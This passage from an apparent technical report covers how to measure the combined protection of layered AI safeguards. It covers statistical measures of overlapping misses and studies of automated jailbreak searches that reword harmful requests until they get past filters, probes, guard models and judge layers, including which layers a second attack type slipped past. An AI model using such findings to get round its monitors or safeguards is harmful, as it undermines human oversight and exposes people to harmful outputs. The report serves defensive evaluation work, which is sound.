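The extremal coefficient, used by statisticians who study extreme events, is closer to n_mult than the Hill numbers are. Suppose they track the highest rainfall each year at K weather stations and rescale the readings so that every station has the same chance of staying below a given level. In a standard class of models, the probability that all K stations stay below the level equals the probability for one station raised to the power θ, the extremal coefficient. It ranges from 1, when their readings always move together, to K, when they are independent. *Likelihood-based inference for max-stable processes* (2009) describes θ as the effective number of independent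 variables. Replacing "this station stays below the level" with "this layer misses the case" gives the equation that defines n_mult, provided all the layers have the same miss rate.

The extremal coefficient comes from outside the two fields in which Yang looked for a precedent. It does not match n_mult exactly, because θ in those models is the same at every level of rainfall, while n_mult may change when an organisation makes its layers stricter or more lenient. *Statistical Modeling of Spatial Extremes* (2012) notes that the coefficient summarises how strongly the variables depend on one another but does not determine their joint distribution. Similarly, a value of n_mult for the whole stack does not show which of its layers overlap.

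The symbol k_eff is already used in genetics, where researchers test many neighbouring genetic variants at once and estimate how many independent tests those amount to. *A Comparison of Methods for Gene-Based Testing That Account for Linkage Disequilibrium* describes several alternative formulas, all computed from the eigenvalues of a matrix of associations between the variants. For two tests with a correlation of 0.4, one formula gives 1.84 and another gives 2. A risk register entry of "k_eff = 1.8" would therefore be ambiguous unless it named the formula.

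### Kish's formula and averaged votes

Researchers who study panels of LLM judges mostly use a different effective number, which comes from survey statistics. People in the same household tend to give similar answers, so interviewing four members of one family yields less information than interviewing four strangers. Leslie Kish's work on survey sampling provides the correction. If k answers all have the same correlation ρ with one another, the effective sample size is

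n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives it for yes-or-no votes. Suppose that k judges each have the same probability p of making an error, and that every pair of judges has an error correlation of ρ. The variance of one judge's error is p(1 − p). The variance of the panel's average error is

p(1 − p) × (1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k.

For m independent judges, the variance of the average would be p(1 − p)/m. Setting the two variances equal and solving for m gives Kish's formula. The factor p(1 − p) cancels, so the result depends on the correlation but not on how often the judges are wrong.

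*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* uses this formula with ρ replaced by the average φ over all pairs of judges, and *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) does the same. The latter adds that if the judges differ in how much their errors vary, the formula describes an average of standardised errors, in which each judge's errors are first put on a common scale. It directly compares the variances of the raw averages only when the judges' error variances are equal. (Kish's name also belongs to a formula for weighted samples, the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Yang cites that version when he distinguishes n_mult from Kish's measure.)

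As a panel grows, n_eff levels off at 1/ρ. *RoPoLL* (2026), a study of how to combine LLM judges' scores, measured the average correlation between judges in a pool of 13. The correlation was 0.49 on two test datasets and 0.71 on a third, which limits n_eff to about 2.0 and 1.4 judges respectively. The study cites these results to support using panels of only three judges.

In a safety stack, however, any one layer can block, so the company needs the probability that all the layers miss at once, not the variance of an average. That probability depends heavily on how rare the misses are.

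Two equally accurate layers with φ fixed at 0.4 show the difference:

| Miss rate of each layer | Joint miss rate | n_mult | Kish's n_eff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35% | 1.51 | 1.43 |
| 10% | 4.6% | 1.34 | 1.43 |
| 1% | 0.41% | 1.20 | 1.43 |
| 0.1% | 0.04% | 1.13 | 1.43 |

Kish's figure stays at 1.43 throughout, while n_mult falls steadily as the layers become more accurate. This is because p² in the exact formula for two layers is negligible when p is small, so the joint miss rate is close to φp. The second layer then misses roughly 40% (φ) of the harmful cases that the first layer missed, however accurate it is. An independent second layer with a 1% miss rate would miss only 1% of them.

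If the company mistook Kish's figure for n_mult, it would understate its risk. For two layers with 1% miss rates, Kish's figure of 1.43 gives a joint miss rate of 0.01^1.43, or about 0.14%. The true joint miss rate is 0.41%, about three times as high.

### The beta-factor model and its ceiling

The beta factor, which engineers set from checklists, gives another way to calculate a joint miss rate. K. N. Fleming introduced the beta-factor model in 1975. Rausand and Lundteigen note that engineers read β both as the fraction of failures that have a common cause and as the conditional probability that a component's failure has a common cause, given that the component has failed.

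For hardware, the calculation includes time, because a hidden fault lasts until someone tests the equipment. For two identical components of which one is enough to prevent the accident, Rausand and Lundteigen give the average probability of failure when needed as roughly

((1 − β)λτ)² / 3 + βλτ / 2,

where λ is the rate of hidden dangerous failures and τ is the time between tests. The first term covers two independent failures and the second covers the shared cause. An AI layer either catches a given email or misses it, so the timing drops out. If each of k layers has a miss rate of p, the joint miss rate is approximately

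P ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)ᵏ.

The second term shrinks quickly as k grows, since it multiplies one small number by itself again and again. The first term doesn't contain k at all. However many layers the company adds, the joint miss rate never drops below βp. Putting P = βp and g = p into the definition of n_mult gives its ceiling:

ln(βp) / ln p = (ln β + ln p) / ln p = 1 + ln β / ln p.

With β at 10%, the stack gets close to the ceiling after only a few layers:

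| Number of layers | n_mult if each layer misses 10% | n_mult if each layer misses 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.74 | 1.48 |
| 3 | 1.97 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| Ceiling | 2.0 | 1.5 |

Under this model, the company's fourth layer would therefore add almost no protection, although each layer shares only a tenth of its misses with the others. Hauge and colleagues suggest values of β up to 20% for oil and gas equipment. At 20%, the ceiling on the effective number is 1.7 for layers with 10% miss rates. More accurate layers have a lower ceiling but still protect better. With β at 10%, the joint miss rate levels off at 1% when each layer misses 10%, and at 0.1% when each layer misses 1%.

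Kish's formula gives a higher number for the same stack. With β and p both at 10%, the miss correlation between any two layers is only about 0.09, so n_eff is about 3.1 for four layers and has a ceiling of about 11. The correlation is low enough that an average of votes keeps improving as many more are added. But the shared cause makes all the layers miss the same cases, so n_mult cannot rise above 2. An operator who looked up "effective number" and used Kish's formula by mistake could believe that a tenth and an eleventh layer were worth buying.

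The ceiling depends on the model's strong assumption that a shared cause disables every component. An employee might still notice an unusual trade name that got past both of the company's term-list filters, in which case two layers would fail together without the whole stack failing. Several models drop this assumption, including one with multiple beta factors, but they need more data. A company that uses the simple model should treat the ceiling as a cautious estimate when its layers have partly different weaknesses.

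### Why correlations between pairs are not enough

Even perfect measurements of every pair of layers do not determine the joint miss rate of three or more. For example, the two stacks below each have three layers, tested on 1,000 harmful emails. In both stacks, every layer misses 100 emails and every pair misses 46 together, so each layer's miss rate is 10% and each pair's φ is 0.4.

| Number of emails | Stack A | Stack B |
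|---|---|---|
| Missed by no layer | 792 | 837 |
| Missed by exactly one layer | 162 | 27 |
| Missed by exactly two layers | 0 | 135 |
| Missed by all three layers | 46 | 1 |
| n_mult | 1.34 | 3.00 |

In stack A, any email that gets past two layers also gets past the third, so the third layer adds no protection. In stack B, the third layer stops 45 of the 46 emails that get past the other two. Stack B's joint miss rate is 0.1%, the same as for three independent layers, even though no two of its layers are independent. Kish's formula, which uses only the pairwise correlations, gives an effective number of 1.67 for both stacks.

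A beta factor estimated from pairs of layers has the same weakness. To reproduce a 4.6% joint miss rate for two layers that each miss 10%, β must be about 43%, which caps the effective number of layers at 1.37. That cap is nearly right for stack A but badly wrong for stack B.

Stack B is artificial, since its layers' failures overlap heavily two at a time but almost never three at a time. Layers that all tend to miss the same difficult emails would look more like stack A. The company can tell which stack it has only by counting the emails that get past every layer. The definition of n_mult requires that count, which gives it an advantage over any figure built from pairs. The drawback is that these emails are the rarest events in the test.

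### When a better layer lowers the number

Because n_mult compares the stack with its own layers, it can fall when a layer improves. Suppose two layers each miss 100 of 1,000 harmful emails, and 10 emails get past both. The layers are independent and n_mult is 2. The company then updates one layer so that it misses only 60, but the other layer was already catching the 40 emails that the updated layer now catches. The same 10 emails still get past both, so P stays the same, while g drops from 10% to about 7.7% and n_mult drops from 2 to 1.8.

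Conversely, if an update made the same layer miss 200 emails, and the other layer caught all 100 of the new misses, n_mult would rise to 2.35. The register entry would look better, even though one layer had become worse and the same number of harmful emails got through. A manager with a target for n_mult could therefore meet it by making a layer worse.

Yang saw the first of these effects in his own tests. Extra rules for cloud services cut his rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but caught nothing that his three-judge stacks had missed. On the test set where the rules had most of their effect, the layer's n_mult with each judge fell. The lower n_mult would mislead only someone who took it as a measure of safety. It described the overlap accurately, because the judges also missed a larger share of the cases that the rule layer still missed.

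For the same reason, a stack with a higher n_mult is not necessarily safer. Two independent layers that each miss half of all harmful cases have an n_mult of 2 and let 25% through. Two layers that each miss 10%, with a φ of 0.4, have an n_mult of 1.34 and let 4.6% through. Yang describes the rate at which harmful cases get through as the product of the layers' independence and their competence on the cases in question. n_mult mainly captures independence.

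Yang therefore uses n_mult to choose layers, not to predict the remaining risk of the finished stack. An operator with several candidate layers can compare how they combine and prefer a pair that overlaps little, as long as each layer is also reasonably accurate on the relevant risk. To find the remaining risk, Yang recommends measuring the assembled stack. In his own study, he counted the harmful actions that each additional layer caught after the existing layers had missed them. Raising g to the power n_mult would add nothing to such a measurement, because it only returns the joint miss rate used to calculate n_mult.

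That rate also applies only to the cases tested. No one in Yang's study adapted the harmful actions to get around the layers, and he warns that a value near 2 does not imply protection against an attacker who targets the cases that every layer misses.

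## Testing the assembled system

Someone who wants the chemical company's assistant to explain how to make a toxic gas needs only one email that gets past all four layers, and they can keep rewording it until they find one. A fixed set of test emails can't show how often such an attacker would succeed, so advocates of assembled testing want the company to attack its complete system, with every layer switched on in its usual order, and record how often the attack works.

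Their other reason applies even without an attacker: tests of each layer alone can't show how one layer changes what the next one receives.

Yang also recommends measuring the assembled stack to find the remaining risk, so the disagreement is mainly about how much an operator can learn from the individual layers. Most of the evidence comes from Alotaibi and Ahmed, who posted their preprint in August 2026 and have since revised it heavily.

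### Three measurements that can disagree

A claim that two layers "fail together" could mean three things, and Alotaibi and Ahmed define a separate measurement for each:

- A tester attacks each layer on its own and checks whether the same harmful requests get past both. The wording that defeats one layer may differ from the wording that defeats the other.
- The tester gives both layers exactly the same texts and checks whether they miss the same ones.
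- The tester attacks the whole stack and counts the requests that get through.

Suppose the company has only its input filter and its judge, and a tester has 20 harmful requests. For ten of them, the tester finds one wording that gets past the filter and a different wording that gets past the judge. For the other ten, the tester finds no wording that gets past either one.

| Test | Result | φ |
|---|---|---|
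| Attack each layer on its own | The same 10 of 20 requests get past each layer | 1 |
| Give both layers the 20 successful wordings | Each layer misses 10, and no wording gets past both | −1 |
| Attack both layers together | Anywhere from 0 to 10 requests get through | Not applicable |

The two layers look like duplicates when they are attacked separately, but perfectly complementary when they are tested on the same wordings. The company can't tell from either result whether some third wording would get past both layers, because a tester attacking the filter alone has no reason to look for one. The stack could fail on anywhere from none to ten of the 20 requests, depending on how many of the ten vulnerable requests have such a wording.

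Testing the assembled stack doesn't show how strong each layer is or how often the layers miss the same attacks. A stack could stop every attack because one layer is very strong, or because no single wording gets past both of two weak layers. Even if both layers miss every wording when tested separately on the same set, the stack might still stop some of them, because one layer may change the text that the other receives.

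The formula for two layers' joint miss rate is correct only when φ is measured on the same inputs for both layers. If φ comes from attacking each layer separately, the formula gives the share of requests for which both attacks succeed, which may be quite different from the share that gets through the whole stack.

### Seven layers and 100 harmful requests

Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven layers around Vicuna-7B-v1.5, a small open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) that refuses relatively few harmful requests. They repeated the work on Llama-2-7b-chat, which is about the same size and refuses far more. The layers were:

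- a likelihood filter, which blocks text that a language model finds improbable
- a token-anomaly check, which looks for unusual surface patterns in the text
- two probes, small classifiers that read the target model's internal activity, one early in its processing and one midway through
- a guard model, an LLM judge with 8 billion parameters that reads both the prompt and the reply
- a refusal prompt, which primes the target model to refuse
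- a perturbation vote, which runs several scrambled copies of the prompt and follows the majority in answering or refusing

The filters and probes were set to block about 1% of ordinary harmless instructions. An attempt succeeded only if every layer let it through and the model then gave an answer that an automated grader rated as harmful. The success rates therefore also reflect the model's own refusals.

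The main attack was an automated search that tried a median of 720 rewordings of each of 100 harmful requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran it three times with independent random choices, which gave 300 attempts against each layer or stack. Against Vicuna with no layers, 74% of attempts succeeded. Alotaibi and Ahmed recorded their hypotheses before the first run and report two departures from their plan.

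### A control with no layers

A φ of 0.6 between two layers attacked separately may not mean that they share a weakness. Some requests are easier than others for any attack, so two runs might agree that closely even if the layers did nothing. To test this, Alotaibi and Ahmed compared the three runs of their attack on Vicuna without any layers. The correlations between the runs were 0.658, 0.637 and 0.564, an average of 0.620.

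No pair of layers exceeded this average by a detectable amount. The fifteen pairs without the guard model had correlations from 0.488 to 0.646. The two probes had the highest, as one might expect of classifiers that read the same network, but they exceeded the control by only 0.026, less than the 0.094 spread among the control's own three values. The six pairs with the guard had correlations of 0.11 or less, because the guard stopped almost everything and left few misses to compare.

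The layers are still not independent, since a φ of 0.6 is far from zero. But the overlap can't be blamed on a particular pair of mechanisms, because in the control, repeated runs of the same attack with no layers present agree just as closely. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute most of the overlap to how hard each request was.

The shared-input test also needed a control. Alotaibi and Ahmed gave every layer the same 800 attack prompts. The likelihood filter and the early probe blocked none of them, so both layers' results were simply those of the bare model. Their φ was therefore exactly 1, which is not evidence that one mechanism duplicates the other. The guard blocked 786 prompts, the middle probe 30 and the token-anomaly check 7, so four of the seven layers did almost nothing against this attack.

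A risk register that ranks layers by the number of attacks they block can put them in the wrong order. On Llama-2, the middle probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but nearly all of those would have failed anyway, and the final outcomes had a φ of 0.965 with those of the bare model. The token-anomaly check blocked only 295 prompts but changed the outcomes much more, lowering φ to 0.520.

### What got past the assembled stack

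An operator who has not tested the assembled system could still predict the result from separate attacks on each layer, by counting the requests that got past every layer. Alotaibi and Ahmed made this prediction for six stacks on Vicuna and then attacked the assembled stacks.

| Stack | Predicted from separate attacks | Measured | Best single layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven layers | 2% | 2% | 3% |
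| Six layers, without the guard | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| Likelihood filter and token-anomaly check | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Both probes | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| Middle probe and refusal prompt | 67% | 76% | 73% |
| Token-anomaly check and perturbation vote | 59% | 66% | 65% |

Without the guard, six layers together let through 57.3% of attempts, compared with the 47.3% expected from their separate results. The best of the six, the perturbation vote, let through 64.7% by itself. An operator would have expected the other five layers to cut that by about 17 percentage points, but they cut it by about 7. None of the four pairs of layers did better than its stronger layer alone.

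With all seven layers in place, including the guard, 7 of 300 attempts succeeded (2.3%), compared with 9 of 300 (3.0%) with the guard alone. The difference is too small to show that the other six layers added anything. Because the guard alone missed so few attempts, the experiment had little chance of detecting an improvement.

The choice of joint rate also changes the effective number. Multiplying the six weaker layers' separate rates would predict that 14% of attempts get through. By Yang's formula, the six layers are equivalent to about 2.3 independent ones if the joint rate comes from the separate attacks, but 1.7 if it comes from the assembled attack. The floor is 1.3. The rates include the model's own refusals, so these values don't describe the layers alone, but they show how much n_mult can change when only the test changes.

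Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between prediction and measurement to interactions among the layers, but for harmful requests, chance could explain much of it. Their prediction counts a request only if every separate search succeeded, and a search sometimes fails through bad luck. For example, two runs against bare Vicuna each succeed on about 74% of requests, but with a φ of 0.62, both succeed on only about 67%. Combining them would underestimate the attack success rate by 7 points, even though there are no layers to interact. The gaps for the four pairs were 7 to 9 points. A prediction for six layers combines six searches, so a request is more likely to be excluded through bad luck. An operator who relies on such predictions will be too optimistic whichever explanation is right, but the study doesn't establish that interactions are the main reason.

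The evidence for interactions between layers is much better on harmless prompts, where no search was involved. Based on the layers' separate refusals, the seven-layer stack would be expected to refuse 60 of the 100 harmless prompts, but it refused 83. On another set of 400 harmless prompts, the expected refusal rate was 90% and the actual rate was 99.5% (398 prompts). No business could use an assistant that refuses so many harmless prompts, and in the first version of the paper Alotaibi and Ahmed call the stack a measurement instrument, not a recommended configuration.

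On Llama-2, the six-layer stack again did worse than predicted, letting through 6.3% of attempts instead of 1.3%. The refusal prompt alone let through 5.3%. None of 300 attempts got past all seven layers. Alotaibi and Ahmed report this as no successful attack found within the search budget, not as a measured zero.

### A change of attacker

Every result so far depends on one type of attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed also tried a second type, in which a language model rewords each request based on the target's replies. The median number of rewordings per request was only 24. The table gives the share of attempts on Vicuna that succeeded under each type of attack.

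| Layer present | First attack | Second attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% |
| Likelihood filter | 72% | 24% |
| Token-anomaly check | 74% | 24% |
| Early probe | 75% | 21% |
| Middle probe | 73% | 21% |
| Perturbation vote | 65% | 19% |
| Refusal prompt | 75% | 7% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% |

Six of the seven layers let through less under the second attack, which is unsurprising because the attacker had a thirtieth as many tries. The guard let through more, 19.3% instead of 3.0%. Fewer tries can't explain that increase, and Alotaibi and Ahmed found that the second attack produced requests that the guard classified as harmless.

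The paper also reports that the guard still stopped about 81% of these attempts, but 78% failed against Vicuna with no layers, so the guard appears to have added little. This comparison may be unfair to the guard, because each search against a layer started from the prompts that the search against the bare model had already found. The refusal prompt had made no difference to the first attack, but it was the strongest layer against the second. A company that ran only the first test could have kept the guard and dropped the refusal prompt, leaving itself exposed to the second attack.

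The likelihood filter blocked every prompt from an attack that adds unnatural-looking text, but none of the fluent prompts from the main search. The filter would have scored perfectly if it had been tested only on the first attack.

Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that measurements of a layer's strength, or of how far layers overlap, apply to a particular combination of stack, attacker and target model. Engineers who model joint failures in hardware can assume that demands on the equipment follow a fixed pattern, even if they don't know what it is, but an attacker can look for what the layers have in common and exploit it. If a test used a weak attacker, Alotaibi and Ahmed advise treating the measured diversity as an upper limit.

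*When is defense in depth unhelpful?* (OscarD, 2025) argues that a capable enough attacker might get past any number of weak layers with very little extra effort, so a defender may do better with one highly secure layer. A commenter, zeshen, objected that safety engineers add barriers because even a great one isn't fully effective, and that this doesn't justify making each one weaker. OscarD replied that a limited budget forces a choice between a few strong layers and many weaker ones. He also notes that a layer unlikely to stop an attacker may still slow the attack or raise an alarm. A test that counts only successful attacks misses these alarms, so a company that relies on alarms should record them too.

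### What changed in revision

The first version of the study appeared under another title and reached a different conclusion about assembled stacks. The main differences, all for Vicuna, are these:

| | First version | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| Independent runs of the main attack | 1 | 3 |
| φ between pairs of layers, without the guard | 0.30 to 0.75 | 0.49 to 0.65 |
| Average φ between runs with no layers | Not measured | 0.62 |
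| Six layers, predicted from separate attacks | 19% | 47% |
| Six layers, measured | 0% | 57% |
| Harmless prompts refused by all seven layers | 81% | 83% |

In the first version, the six-layer stack did far better than predicted from the separate attacks, because the search never found a prompt that got past all six layers. Alotaibi and Ahmed concluded that such predictions overstate the risk, but in the revision they found that the predictions understate it.

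At least two features of the revised experiment could help explain the reversal. The first version set the layers' thresholds using the same harmless prompts on which it later measured false refusals, while the revision used outside data. The first version had already tested the effect of that change, which raised attackers' success rate against the token-anomaly check from 35% to 64%. The revised searches also start from prompts that worked against the bare model, so they are less likely to find nothing. A result of 0% can therefore mean that the stack is strong or that the tester didn't search well enough, and an operator should try a better search before believing it.

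In the first version, Alotaibi and Ahmed recommended using φ to choose layers that overlap little and then testing the assembled stack. After adding the control, they still recommend testing the stack, but they no longer think their correlations show which layers could substitute for one another. Yang still uses n_mult to choose layers, though with different layers from theirs and a fixed set of cases.

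In the revision, Alotaibi and Ahmed also acknowledge that searches in an earlier version shared one stream of random numbers. When neither of two layers blocks or changes anything, searches that share a stream make the same choices and find the same prompts. The layers then appear to fail together because the same search ran twice.

They don't identify the version with this flaw, and the first version's results don't settle whether it was that one. The first version used a single random seed, which is consistent with the flaw. But the outcomes for its likelihood filter and middle probe differed on 18 of 100 requests, while marking the same answers twice changed only about 6% of verdicts, so those two searches were probably not exact copies. The first version could still have the flaw, because a layer that blocks even a few prompts changes the course of its search. The flaw could also have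 been in an unpublished draft. In any case, the correlations of 0.30 to 0.75 are hard to interpret because the first version had no repeated runs without layers to compare them with.

### Objections to assembled testing

Testing the assembled system takes a lot of computing, which is an obvious objection, but an operator who wants adversarial evidence would need even more to test the layers separately. At 720 rewordings for each of 100 requests, three runs against a single stack take about 216,000 tries, and attacking seven layers separately takes seven times as many. The computing can also be manageable for small models. The experiments in the first version took roughly 60 hours on graphics processors, about half of it on jobs that produced no reported results.

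It is harder to avoid repeating the test. Alotaibi and Ahmed treat the same seven layers in a different order as a different system, and a new model or threshold would also call for a new test. A human layer is also hard to test, since no employee can review 72,000 drafts per run. Alotaibi and Ahmed had a similar problem with their guard model, which was too expensive to run on every try, so they ran it only at intervals, on the most promising prompts. The chemical company could likewise have its employee review only the drafts that had already got past the automated layers.

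Critics can also say that the results apply only to the configuration tested. Yang, whose description fits the first version of the study, notes that only one of the seven layers is an LLM judge and none is a hand-written rule layer. The chemical company has two rule layers, so it can't assume that its own stack would behave the same way.

Tests on newer models give further reason for caution about relying on other organisations' results. *NRT-Bench* (2026) tested attacks on language models acting as operators in simulated control rooms. In one setting, turning on a full set of guardrail layers cut attack success by 16.7 percentage points when GPT-5.4-mini was the operator, but raised it by 9.8 points when Claude Haiku 4.5 was. One plausible reason is that the guardrails act on structured outputs such as action requests, and Claude Haiku 4.5 put more of its harmful output into ordinary prose.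 *NRT-Bench* covers too few scenarios to establish a general pattern. Still, a company that had tested its guardrails with one model and then switched to the other could have made itself less safe without knowing it. This strengthens the case for testing one's own system rather than copying another organisation's figures into a risk register.

The age and size of the target models are a more serious limitation. Vicuna and Llama-2 date from 2023 and are small by current standards. Alotaibi and Ahmed say their study doesn't show that the same results would hold for frontier models, proprietary stacks or multi-turn conversations. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) provides some evidence from newer systems. It reports tests of 19 attacks and 15 defences on nine open and proprietary models. Without added defences, one attack succeeded on 98 of 100 harmful requests against GPT-4o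 and 60 against Claude Sonnet 4, so vulnerability to jailbreaks isn't confined to models as weak as Vicuna.

Luo and Han are also more optimistic about stacking. They found that no single defence was best everywhere, but that well-chosen combinations greatly improved safety with little loss of usefulness. They judged combinations partly by how well the defended model still answered ordinary questions, and ruled out those that impaired it too much before testing them against attacks. The seven-layer stack that refused 83 of 100 harmless prompts had not been selected this way, which may partly explain the difference.

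Luo and Han compared defences mostly on Vicuna and GPT-3.5, where attacks succeed often enough to reveal differences, and then reported that the defences also worked on GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. They chose their attacks by how well they worked on undefended models, so a good result is weaker evidence that the finished stack would resist someone who adapts an attack to it.

An assembled test produces one success rate, which doesn't show which layer to change. The usual remedy is to remove a layer and test again. When Alotaibi and Ahmed removed the guard, attack success rose from 2.3% to 57.3%, so the guard was almost certainly the layer stopping the first attack.

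Removing a layer to test it can give misleading results when the layer receives only part of the traffic. Suppose the company's input filter sends suspicious emails to the judge and lets the rest skip it. If the company removes the judge, the suspicious emails go straight through, which makes the judge look valuable. But a judge that answered "unsafe" every time would have stopped them all. The judge is useful only if it can also recognise the harmless emails among the suspicious ones, which removing it doesn't test.

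*Deletion Is Not Substitution* (2026) studies layered defences against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material a model reads. For 16 of the 19 defences in its sample, each layer's contribution was measured by removing or isolating the layer. The paper recommends also replacing the layer with a constant output and comparing the results. In the system it studied, neither fixing a fault in one layer nor replacing that layer with a much stronger classifier changed the overall outcome much, because the layer could affect only the traffic that reached it. An operator who had seen only the removal test might have paid for the stronger classifier and gained little.

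## Whether different kinds of layer fail on different cases

An organisation usually has to choose its layers before it has a stack to test. The common advice is to choose layers that work differently, such as a list of forbidden terms and a language model, or that come from different suppliers. If either difference reliably made layers fail on different cases, the chemical company could credit two layers as independent from their design alone. Otherwise, it would have to measure how much their failures overlap.

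Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment was unlikely to show whether different mechanisms complement one another, because several of their seven layers blocked almost nothing. Yang tested this more directly, using layers that each stop most harmful cases.

### A rule layer and four judges

An AI agent with access to tools can delete a production database or publish a password in one step, so operators add layers that check its proposed actions before they run. Yang compared five such layers on the same 1,119 proposed actions, of which 560 should have been blocked, 379 allowed and 180 given a warning. He counted misses among the 560.

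The actions are from three collections. The first 300 came from AgentTrust, a safety system Yang also developed, and its developers had used them to tune its rules. The same team wrote another 630 after freezing a version of the rules, then patched the rules where those actions exposed gaps. The last 189, which concern cloud services, databases and similar infrastructure, were written with a language model, and an independent human annotator checked their labels.

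The rule layer is AgentTrust's default set of 174 text patterns. The four judges are language models: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and versions of Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Each judge could answer "allow", "warn", "block" or "review", which refers the action to a human. Unless otherwise stated, the figures below count a referral as a miss, because the test included no human to act on it. Yang hid each action's written description from the judges because 126 of the 560 descriptions of harmful actions contained a word that gave away the answer. Nobody reworded the actions to get past the layers.

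| Stack | Harmful actions that every layer missed, out of 560 | n_mult | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges (six pairs) | 27 to 53 | 1.22 to 1.44 | 1.02 to 1.17 |
| The three Anthropic judges | 32 | 1.46 | 1.13 |
| All four judges | 19 | 1.65 | 1.13 |
| Rule layer and one judge (four pairs) | 7 to 14 | 1.86 to 2.09 | 1.01 to 1.09 |
| Rule layer and all four judges | 2 | 2.77 | 1.14 |

The rule layer paired with any single judge let through fewer harmful actions than all four judges used together. A register that listed only the number of layers would wrongly rank the four judges as the safer stack.

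The correlations show the same split. The correlation (φ) between judges ranged from 0.33 to 0.60, and all six values were too high to explain by chance. The correlation between the rule layer and a judge ranged from −0.03 to 0.05, and none of the four values differed detectably from zero. Multiplying the miss rates of the rule layer and a judge therefore gives nearly the correct rate at which both miss.

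The figure for all five layers is much less certain than the others because it is based on only two joint misses. Its 95% interval runs from 2.14 to 3.81, so the five layers could be equivalent to anywhere from just over two to nearly four independent ones.

Yang also repeated the test with the Anthropic judges fixed to particular versions. Pairs of judges were then equivalent to 1.20 to 1.37 independent layers, and the rule layer paired with one judge to 1.88 to 2.18. The difference between the two kinds of pair therefore remains when the judge versions change. The repeat doesn't show whether it would appear on new actions, because it used the same actions and reused the verdicts of the rule layer and GPT-5.5.

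### What a layer adds to three others

Yang also measured directly what a new layer adds. For each of the four possible stacks of three judges, he took the harmful actions that all three judges missed and counted how many the rule layer caught and how many the fourth judge caught.

| Existing stack | Missed by all three judges | Caught by the rule layer | Caught by the fourth judge |
|---|---|---|---|
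| GPT-5.5 and two Anthropic judges | 19 | 17 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 and another two | 22 | 19 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 and the remaining two | 25 | 22 | 6 |
| The three Anthropic judges | 32 | 28 | 13 |
| Total | 98 | 86 | 22 |

The totals count some actions more than once, because the 19 actions that got past all four judges appear in every row. On average, a three-judge stack missed about 25 actions, of which the rule layer caught 21 or 22 and a fourth judge caught 5 or 6. For one of the three-judge stacks, the fourth judge caught none of the missed actions.

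A layer's accuracy on its own was a poor guide to what it added to a stack. The extra cloud rules caught 15 harmful actions in the cloud collection that the rule layer had missed, and cut that layer's miss rate by 20%. They added nothing to the three-judge stacks, because all four judges had already caught all 15. The list of 50 patterns missed 85.7% of harmful actions, so an operator comparing miss rates would have chosen the cloud rules over it, but it added nine catches across the four stacks.

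Better rules can still be useful. Yang tested only one set of extra rules, and nearly all of its effect was on one collection. The rules would also matter more to an operator with no judges.

### Limits of the rule layer's advantage

On the cloud actions, the rule layer missed 46 of the 87 it should have blocked, or 52.9%. AgentTrust's developers hadn't written the default rules for that domain. On the other two collections it missed about 6%, but the developers had tuned the rules on one and patched them after working with the other, so that figure makes the layer look better than it is.

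How much a fully independent layer helps still depends on its own accuracy. If the chemical company's judge misses 10% of harmful emails, its term list misses 53%, and the two fail independently, their joint miss rate would be 5.3%. If the company assumed that the list also missed 10%, it would expect a joint miss rate of 1%.

The cloud actions also don't settle how independent the rule layer is. The rule layer paired with one judge had an n_mult of 1.75 to 2.05, close to the value for two independent layers, but the floors for those pairs were already 1.54 to 1.73 because the rule layer was much weaker than the judges. Pairs of judges had values of 1.26 to 1.62, with floors of 1.07 to 1.31. Measured from their floors, the two groups overlap, and 87 actions are too few to separate them. Within each of the three collections, the intervals for the two groups overlap in nearly every comparison,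 and only the combined data show a clear difference.

Combining the collections may also hide some dependence. The rule layer did much worse on the cloud actions than elsewhere and the judges did better, which makes their misses look less related when the collections are combined. Yang checked this with an odds ratio, which divides the rule layer's odds of missing an action that a judge missed by its odds of missing one that the judge caught, so a value of 1 means no association. With referrals counted as catches, the ratios for the four pairs ranged from 0.72 to 2.19 in the combined data and from 1.74 to 3.96 when actions were compared only within their own collection. None of the within-collection ratios is statistically distinguishable from 1, so the data are compatible with both independence and a moderate overlap.

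Yang's other check used harmful commands from RedCode-Exec, a benchmark written by another team. Every layer missed most of the 558 commands that all the layers judged, with the rule layer missing 431 and the three Anthropic judges missing between 336 and 407 each. On the normalised scale, where 0 is complete overlap and 1 is independence, the rule layer with one judge scored 0.43 to 0.49 and pairs of judges scored 0.11 to 0.19. Mixing kinds of layer still helped more than adding a second judge, but the rule layer and a judge were only about halfway to independence. Full independence wouldn't have made that combination safe, since multiplying the two miss rates gives a joint miss rate of 47% to 56%.

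The study therefore gives a good reason to try a rule layer beside a judge, but the size of the benefit may not carry over to another organisation. It also compares only two mechanisms, pattern matching and general-purpose chat models. Yang didn't test a third, such as a permission system that denies an agent any access to the production database.

### Judges from different vendors

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper about AI systems that write, defend and attack software, explains why a judge from another vendor may add less independence than it seems to. Its training procedure is different and its base model usually is too, but vendors typically train on much of the same public text. Ghanem argues that organisations must measure independence for each pair instead of inferring it from the vendors. He regards fixed rules and formal proofs as different in kind from a learned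 judge, but only for the faults they cover.

Yang's measurements of judges support that argument. He added a judge from a third vendor, DeepSeek, on the two collections that AgentTrust's developers had held out from tuning from the start, which contain 431 harmful actions. The DeepSeek judge's φ was 0.40 to 0.50 with the four existing judges and 0.06 with the rule layer. A pair made up of DeepSeek and another judge counted as 1.26 to 1.34 layers, almost the same as the 1.22 to 1.32 for two Anthropic judges. The lowest value for a DeepSeek pair, 1.26, came from pairing it with GPT-5.5.

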